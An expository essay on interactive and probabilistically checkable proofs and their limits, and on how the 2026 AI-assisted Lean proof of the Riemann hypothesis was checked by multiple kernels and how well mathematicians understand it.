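In December 1989, Lund and colleagues overturned the general belief among theorists that interactive proofs could confirm little more than ordinary certificates. They did this with a protocol for checking a quantity called the permanent. If a table shows which of 20 workers can do which of 20 jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments. For a table this size, the protocol has less than a one in a hundred trillion chance of accepting a wrong count.

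The permanent also comes close to a proved gap between finding and checking. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this does not settle P versus NP. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so a fast program for the permanent might still exist.

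Less than two weeks after the permanent protocol, Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that these are exactly the questions whose "yes" answers a fast verifier can confirm by questioning one prover. Aaronson's examples include which player can force a win from a given position in Hex or Reversi, on a board of any size. Chess on larger boards also qualifies if the rules limit the length of the game. So a perfect player could in principle prove to a beginner with a laptop that a move wins, even though grandmasters cannot judge a chess program's best moves by looking at them. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge draw on the same theory.

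The equation also means that no verifier with a single prover can go beyond PSPACE. Given enough time, a computer with modest memory could explore every way the conversation might go and work out the prover's best chance of convincing the verifier. It could therefore answer any question that the conversation could settle.

Some proofs are too long to read. If one line out of 17 million is wrong, someone who reads 20 lines at random has about a 1 in 850,000 chance of finding it. Arora, Lund and colleagues proved in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* that a prover can rewrite certificates to avoid this problem. Their result is part of the PCP theorem, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs". Every NP question has a certificate format that lets the verifier read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is. She always accepts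 a correct certificate, and she rejects any supposed certificate for a false claim at least half the time. Aaronson puts the number of bits at 10 or 20, so twenty repetitions would take a few hundred bits and leave less than a one in a million chance of accepting a false claim.

The format works by spreading every error throughout the converted proof. Something similar happens in sum-check, where a false line disagrees with the true one at 96 or more of the 97 points. So a weak judge could check a proof of any length by reading very little of it, as long as somebody has written it out in full and converted it. Proof checkers such as Lean instead go through every step, which is usually feasible for a computer.

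A judge can check still more by questioning two provers who cannot talk to each other, like a detective with suspects in separate cells. In an example adapted from *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020), two provers claim that a school, where every pupil has the same number of rivals, can divide its pupils into two classes so that at least 90% of pairs of rivals are separated. The judge picks a pair of rivals at random, then asks each prover which class one of them is in, choosing the pupil at random for each prover. If both questions are about the same pupil, the answers must match, and otherwise they must differ. Provers who answer from such a division can pass at least 95% of the time. If no division separates more than 60% of the pairs, they can pass at most 90% of the time, so a thousand rounds would nearly always distinguish the two cases.

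The theorem in the paper's title concerns separated provers who share entangled particles, whose measurements are linked in ways that ordinary objects cannot reproduce. Entanglement can help provers cheat, but it also lets the judge set harder tests. Ji and colleagues showed that a fast judge can use such provers to confirm the "yes" answer to any question in RE, the class of questions whose "yes" answers a computer would eventually confirm, given unlimited time. One such question is whether a given program will ever stop. If it does, the provers can pass the judge's test every time, and if it never does, they pass at most half the time. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) describes RE as a "seemingly silly upper bound" on what such a judge could check, but the theorem shows that the judge can reach it.

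So a judge could learn from a short conversation that a program will stop after running for longer than the age of the universe. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves a counterpart for programs that never stop, using a different mathematical model of entanglement. Neither result describes a system that people could build for general use. No program can calculate in advance how much entanglement the provers would need, because such a program could be used to solve Turing's halting problem.

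### Where the theory stops helping people

These theorems all apply to questions that are stated exactly. Sum-check needs a definite g and a definite total, so even the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic causes difficulties. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues developed a version for totals that are only roughly right in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*. Its protection weakens as the error in a false claim approaches the tolerance that the verifier allows. The question of which economic policy is best over thirty years has no formula to start from. Economists could substitute an exact question, such as which policy gives the highest income in a particular model. A verifier might then confirm the answer with near certainty, but this wouldn't check whether the model resembles the country.

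The theory also assumes that the verifier follows the rules perfectly. An occasional slip in arithmetic does limited harm, since she can repeat the test. A mistake the prover can foresee is much worse. Suppose the prover in the sum-check example claims the false total of 12 and knows the verifier always picks x = 10. It can send 61x + 24. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 85, which sum to 109, or 12 modulo 97, so the message passes. At x = 10 it gives 634, which is 52 modulo 97, the same as the true line. From then on the prover can answer honestly, and the verifier will accept the false total every time. Aaronson makes the same point about Merlin, who could cheat if he could see into Arthur's study.

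Dice would solve that problem, but a real verifier also depends on a computer and software. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of an error bound for the protocol. This makes a flaw in the theory very unlikely, but a bug in the program somebody runs could still cause it to accept a false answer.

An honest prover may also need more computing power than anyone has. Katz calculates in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* that the prover's work roughly doubles with every variable. Forty variables are manageable, but a hundred would mean about 10^30 cases. Shamir's general method requires even more work, and can take exponentially longer than the computation whose result it proves. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a method that avoids this for computations with a limited number of layers, where many steps in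 each layer happen at once. The prover does only moderately more work than the original computation, and the verifier does far less.

That is useful to someone who rents a remote computer and wants to check its results, but less so when an AI system reaches an answer by something closer to judgement. A chess program that beats every grandmaster usually relies on a very good estimate of which move is best, without working out the game to the end, and the theorems do not turn that estimate into a proof.

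Sometimes the obstacle is the length of the proof. Gödel's speed-up theorem, from 1936, shows that some statements have short proofs in one formal system but only impossibly long ones in another. Let S be a formal system rich enough for arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S of fewer than 10^100 symbols". If G had such a proof, S would prove something false. So if S is reliable, G is true. S can also prove G by going through every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols and showing that none is a proof of G, but that proof has at least 10^100 symbols. The visible universe has about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write the proof down, and a checker couldn't read even a few random places in it.

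Yet the argument just given establishes G in a few lines. It adds one assumption to S, that S is reliable. Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency. People who accept only S may therefore be unable to establish a statement that is easy to establish for people who accept slightly more. If an AI system offered a short proof that relied on a new axiom, people could check every step but would still have to decide whether to believe the axiom.

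Even when everything works, the verifier may be convinced that a statement is true without understanding why. Aaronson distinguishes proofs that explain, and proofs that consist of formal steps, from a newer kind, which is any process that can end in a certain way only if the statement is true. Arthur's conversation with Merlin is of the newer kind, though a false claim has a tiny chance of being accepted. Merlin tells Arthur only which network Arthur started with. Arthur already knew that, so he learns that the networks differ but nothing about how they differ.

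Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, given standard assumptions about encryption, someone with an ordinary proof of any theorem can convince a checker that the proof exists without revealing it. In 2011 Aaronson gave the example of a mathematician who has proved the Riemann hypothesis and wants to convince the experts without letting them steal the proof. The experts could become practically certain that the mathematician had a proof, but would learn nothing about it except a limit on its length.

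Arthur also cannot use the conversation to convince anyone else. A transcript would prove nothing, because he knew the right answer to each of his questions and could have written Merlin's part himself. With a formal proof, anyone who doubts the result can run the check again.

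## What did people still have to check in the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The mathematician Thomas Hales turned to formal proof after human referees failed to finish checking his work. In 1998 he and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, dating from 1611, that equal balls can't be packed more densely than oranges in a grocer's pyramid, which fill about 74% of the space. The proof combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years and then gave up, exhausted. The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees strongly believed that the approach was right, but they never certified the whole proof.

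In 2003 Hales launched a project to write the proof out so completely that a program could check every step. The team finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, with about 500,000 lines of code. They corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. This settled the theorem, but the team had formalised a heavily revised proof, so they could not say the 1998 version was free of errors.

Hales also says the weakest link in the project was a statement he translated by hand from one proof checker to another. The team had proved that result in the first checker, and the main checker, which they used for the rest of the proof, took his translation as an assumption. No program confirmed that the two versions were equivalent, so people had to compare them.

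### A proof released as code

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The real part of 3 + 2i is 3.) The extended function is zero at every negative even number. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a smooth estimate.

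On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof checker, in 175,187 files. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. Hales's referees had a manuscript to read, but Alpöge released only the code because he considered his written version, which was more than 250,000 pages long, unreadable.

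The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which they expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified both it and the formal statement of the theorem. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. At a line a minute, a full-time reader would need about eight months for the shorter version, instead of 142 years for the original. Mathematicians have since begun trying to understand the argument, but the certification didn't depend on their success.

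### How a kernel checks a proof

The kernel is the small part of a proof checker that checks whether each step is valid. Suppose Lean already has a proof, called h, that every multiple of 4 is even. To prove that 12 is even, the code applies h to the number 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel confirms that these are what h requires and accepts the result as a proof that 12 is even. If the code instead supplies a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3, the kernel rejects it. A long proof contains a huge number of steps like this, along with calculations that the kernel redoes.

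The kernel only has to check the proof. Other parts of Lean, or an AI system, may search for it, but a working kernel rejects any invalid step they produce, so their mistakes can't get an invalid proof accepted. The 17 million lines are therefore a certificate in the sense used in complexity theory.

The steps of a proof start from axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. One lets mathematicians pick an element from any nonempty collection. Someone could cheat by adding an axiom that asserts the theorem, so checkers also list every axiom that a proof uses.

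### Four tests

Eight days before the release, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Xena Project is the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The joint statement used his questions as its criteria:

1. Does the formal statement say what people mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
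3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Do independent checkers accept the proof?

Only the question about meaning needs human judgement, but the others can take a lot of computing. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. At 13 million lines, it was 26 times as long as the Kepler proof. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about it until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. Compiling without errors isn't sufficient either, because the build may skip the file that contains the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells people to check for this.

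Code can also compile and prove the wrong thing. An author could give the name "RiemannHypothesis" to an easier statement somewhere in the 17 million lines. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short separate file that states the theorem using only Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs compared the statement in that file with the one Alpöge's code proves and found that they match. Mathlib has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

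The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published his checks on the day of the release. These are the main results from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compilation | 175,187 files | no errors |
| Axioms | 5 main theorems | only the three standard axioms |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | 175,187 files | no rejections |
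| nanoda, an independent checker | the whole exported proof | accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof | 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other items | accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, another checker | 175,187 files | accepted |
| Comparison of statements by con-leche | 5 main theorems | all match |

Five files hit lean4lean's default step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof that evening, but the joint statement lists the kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof.

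Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same AI system that had helped to write the proof. People don't have to take Claude's word for the results, because the verdicts come from the checkers, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and repeat the main check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of the original on servers at the University of Waterloo found no errors. His team also ran six kernels on the short edition, and all of them accepted it.

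### Bugs in the checkers

A kernel is also a program and can have bugs, and events in 2026 weakened confidence in Lean's. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

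In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains what happened. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof contained an expression that got past both checkers. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that rechecking adds much. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He adds that when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a specialised AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every one the system found. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, but it also shows how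 quickly AI can find bugs that a dishonest prover could use.

In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text. The bug made Lean display a tiny, meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. It was outside the kernel's logic, but it affected versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so it matters that other programs, including one written in another language, also accepted the proof. They worked from an exported file of plain data, so any harmful code hidden in the original could not run. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends this kind of caution for all unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it puts in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

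Joachim Breitner built con-leche in response to the kernel bugs (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). With an ordinary checker, people have to trust that the programmers made no serious mistakes. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's method cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. The formal proof therefore protects against flaws in Lean's logic as well as mistakes in the code.

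The compiler that turns con-leche into a program a computer can run may still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Con-ron also accepted the Riemann proof, and De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

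This checking is somewhat circular. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. But for a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to pass, the official kernel would have to be wrong about both con-leche and the Riemann proof, and nanoda and the other checkers would have to miss the error too. Nobody can rule this out completely, but even in 2015 Hales and colleagues judged formal proofs in their system more reliable than peer review "by orders of magnitude", and they had fewer independent checkers than Sutherland.

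### The twenty lines left to read

With the proof left to machines, people still had to read what it proves. The Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statements for the five main theorems, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. The Riemann hypothesis itself takes one line of Mathlib after its name, which breaks down as follows:

| In Lean | In words |
| --- | --- |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s, |
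| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) is zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not a negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) is zero and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers starting from 0, so multiplying n + 1 by −2 gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The "1 / 2" also needs checking, because Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, which would make 1/2 equal to 0. Here the real part of s is a real number, so Lean treats 1/2 as a real number too.

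The clause excluding 1 is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, while the zeta function grows without limit near 1 and has no value there. Mathlib's construction involves a division by zero at 1, and Lean defines the result of dividing by zero as 0, so the function happens to get a value of about −0.977. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes the construction. If the value had been 0, the formal statement without the clause would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with primes. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis didn't exclude 1, and it took two other experts, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, to notice the possible error in that single line. The value isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference, and Lean can prove that too.

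A reader also needs to know that "riemannZeta" is the zeta function. Mathlib's definition is technical, but readers don't need to follow it because they can check its consequences instead. Mathlib includes proofs that the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties.

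The other four theorems need more care, because three of their statements are new to the release. They concern relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, which help count the primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Two of these statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. The statement about all L-functions would be false if "greater than 0" became "at least 0", because some L-functions contain a factor such as 1 − 2^(−s), which is zero at s = 2πi/ln 2, where the real part is 0.

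The original and the short edition also use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found some differences in the lower-level definitions but had not formally checked whether the two versions are equivalent. Anyone who relies on the short edition alone therefore still has a small amount of checking to do.

### Statements that look right and are not

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a false formal version that looks right at first glance: for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean compiles it without an error.

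Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof would compile. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone restricted a, b and c to prime numbers by mistake. If a and b are both odd or both 2, cⁿ is even, so c must be 2, which is too small. If a is 2 and b is odd, c is odd and at least b + 2, and (b + 2)ⁿ is already greater than bⁿ + 2ⁿ. This proof is complete and every kernel would accept it, but it doesn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

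The danger grows with the length of the statement. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet have. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code on top of Mathlib. If an AI system produced a formal proof of it, someone would have to check that those lines correctly express the conjecture.

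The company Axiom Math has already reached this point with the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the theorem says that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The definitions that matter for the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

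Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem that the list is complete would be false. But if one of the families accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would still be true, though worthless. So the proof is good evidence against omissions, but people still have to check that no definition on the list is too broad.

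Sometimes the code doesn't contain the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question about algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so a reader would be misled only by assuming that Lean had checked the main result of every paper that came with Lean code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the text and code of many of OpenAI's other papers differ in subtle or significant ways.

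Careful authors can also claim more than their formal proofs establish. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site's staff applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. They conclude that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument, so it gives no assurance that the argument is right. This mismatch doesn't make the theorem doubtful, and Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that the solution is correct. Similarly, Hales's team settled the Kepler conjecture with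 a different proof from the one the referees had read. Alpöge avoided the problem by releasing no written proof.

### Does a ceiling reappear in the definitions?

Machines can check that one formal statement implies another, but a person has to check that at least one of them matches what people mean. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this problem has no general solution. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder, in a precise sense, than deciding whether a program will ever stop. Like Turing's theorem, their result rules out only a method that works in every case, and people can often settle a particular ambiguity by asking the author or rewriting the sentence.

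The limits in the examples so far are practical. At one line a minute, 5,600 lines of definitions would take about 93 hours to check. Real checking is slower and needs specialists, but a few experts in each sporadic group could divide the work and might finish in weeks. They could also write a second set of definitions independently and prove in Lean that the two sets agree. Once a concept is in Mathlib and hundreds of people have used it, later statements can rely on it. Stating the Riemann hypothesis took one line only because Loeffler, Stoll and others had already formalized the zeta function.

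This work could still become a bottleneck if AI systems produce theorems faster than people can check definitions. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. If one line in a thousand were a definition that people needed to read, one person reading a line a minute would take about eight years of full-time work to read those million lines. AI systems can help by flagging suspicious definitions and testing them on known examples, but people would then need some reason to trust the tests.

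A hard ceiling is more plausible for theorems about new concepts. Suppose an AI system defined a kind of object that no mathematician had thought of and proved something deep about it. People could follow the definition symbol by symbol and confirm the proof, but they might have no idea what the objects were or why anyone would care about them. They would have no earlier idea of the objects to compare the definition with. This resembles Chomsky's suggestion that human limits may apply to forming questions as well as answering them. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because mathematicians had known what it meant since 1859.

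## Can people come to understand answers they could not have found?

People may later come to understand an answer that nobody understands now, or it may always be beyond them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. People can follow some ideas that they are unlikely to think of themselves. Other ideas might need concepts that people can't form, as McGinn believes the explanation of consciousness does.

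Pierucci and colleagues think language models may use concepts of the second kind internally. They argue that the internal states of an idealised model can be sorted in more ways than there are finite descriptions. This doesn't settle whether any real model uses a distinction that nobody could describe, which they treat as a question for experiments.

The obvious test is whether people eventually understand a result. If they do, it was ahead of them but not beyond their understanding. If they don't, it may be beyond them, but they may also need more time, or nobody may have tried to understand it. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a usable standard for mathematics, that the people who publish a result should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

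### Three results that people understood quickly

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, requiring only that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October.

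Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University both worked on understanding the proof. They were unusually well placed to do so because they had pioneered some of its techniques.

Researchers also quickly understood the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow reported that they posted simpler proofs within days of its announcement in late October. Simplifying a proof usually requires seeing which parts matter, so the simpler proofs are better evidence of understanding than a summary would be, unless an AI system did the simplifying.

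The third case is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on most random inputs. AI found a proof in early November, and Aaronson wrote later that month that experts had gone through it and understood it. All three problems already had specialists who knew what had been tried before and could start reading at once.

### The Riemann proof after two weeks

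The Riemann proof is a harder test. A few days after the certification, Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge's four-page announcement sketches some of the ideas, but it didn't help much. One expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* thought the announcement read as though an insane person had written it, and took it seriously only because of the Lean code.

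Alpöge's unpublished written version would have been little better. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted the figure of more than 250,000 pages was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages.

Rubinstein finished a 164-page guide to the argument on 21 November, the day of the certification, and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. He wrote it with three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from three ingredients. Two are estimates about Dirichlet characters, the repeating patterns of numbers used to define Dirichlet L-functions. He proves both from published theorems. The third, which he calls the main inequality, is an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. Number theorists have long known that zeros away from the line would make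 the distribution of primes more uneven, so a tight enough limit on the right sum could plausibly rule them out.

However, the guide only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of them outright, and it marks which inputs it takes from the Lean code. A reader who has mastered the guide understands part of the argument. They can explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, but not fully why the inequality holds, because much of that remains unexplained in the thirteen hypotheses.

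The proof has plenty of other willing readers. McBurnett lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein, a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that marks the steps taken on trust, and an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki that links the argument to the code line by line. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Thorne, a number theorist.

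The mathematics used in the proof gives some reason to expect that these readers will succeed. Alpöge set out to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Zador warns that these numbers are rough, because he is not a mathematician and the sorting was automatic and relied on the names of files and results. If they are even roughly right, much of the difficulty is breadth, and a group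 of mathematicians could have the combined expertise to follow the proof even if no single member does.

Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. By that measure the first week went well, since the compact edition of the rewritten proof is roughly 150 times shorter than the original, which has about 113,000 lines, about 76,000 of them code. But the readable edition is much longer than the compact one, so making a proof shorter is not the same as making it clearer.

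Mathematicians have had mixed success in finding simpler proofs of difficult results. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete, 500-page proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Four other mathematicians found a simpler proof in 1997, but they still needed a computer. People can follow the strategy of either computer proof, and perhaps there is no deeper reason why four colours are enough.

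Two weeks is very little time in any case. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians took about three years to write the long accounts that filled in his arguments. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) credits their work with getting the proof accepted. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas of the Riemann proof to take years too.

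One sign of faster progress is that, within ten days of the release, Axiom Math had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems are correct. A person or an AI system evidently understood the method well enough to use it elsewhere, but we can't tell from the extension how much of that understanding was human.

### What happened to the human-written proof

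On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, a Stanford researcher who had started the work 12 years earlier and used no AI. It seemed that people might soon have a human-written proof to read. According to *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 大皖新闻, the draft covered a wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof. Masullo knew that it had some gaps and had hoped to spend another year fixing them.

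Readers using AI found errors within eight hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then began formalising the draft in Lean. McBurnett reports that by 30 November they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some may be easily repaired slips, but they also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo would have to prove the hypothesis to justify that step. The draft therefore does not currently prove the hypothesis, although parts of it may still be useful.

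The two cases show that readability has little to do with correctness. Masullo's draft was in ordinary mathematical language and failed, while 17 million lines of code that nobody had read were correct. People may also fail to understand a proof that another person wrote. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a statement about how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had misread him. A journal published the papers in 2021, but Fukui notes that mathematicians have not generally accepted the proof. By contrast, Masullo's readers needed only ten days to assess his argument, because they could make every step explicit and test it.

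### Learning from stronger players

Chess and Go players have had longer to learn from machines that surpass them. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that today's top grandmasters study extensively with chess programs and are stronger than those of any earlier generation. Yet the best programs often play in ways that even these grandmasters cannot fully explain.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people some of this missing knowledge. They used AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. The experiment had four stages:

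1. The team compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games.
3. They also required each concept to be teachable. A weaker version of AlphaZero trained on examples of the concept, and the team checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions involving the same concept.
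4. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each grandmaster attempted 12 or 16 puzzles before seeing the solutions and the same number afterwards. All four did better the second time, with gains ranging from 6 percentage points (one more puzzle out of 16) to 42 (five more out of 12).

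Those numbers are encouraging but weak evidence. If the lessons had no effect and both sets of puzzles were equally hard, each player would have at most an even chance of improving, so all four would improve at most one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the gain may come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, which a player might do by picking up a pattern without being able to explain it.

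The experiment still shows that researchers can extract knowledge from a superhuman program and present it in a form that experts can probably learn from. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge experts could learn this way, because the team filtered out concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, probably including any that humans couldn't understand.

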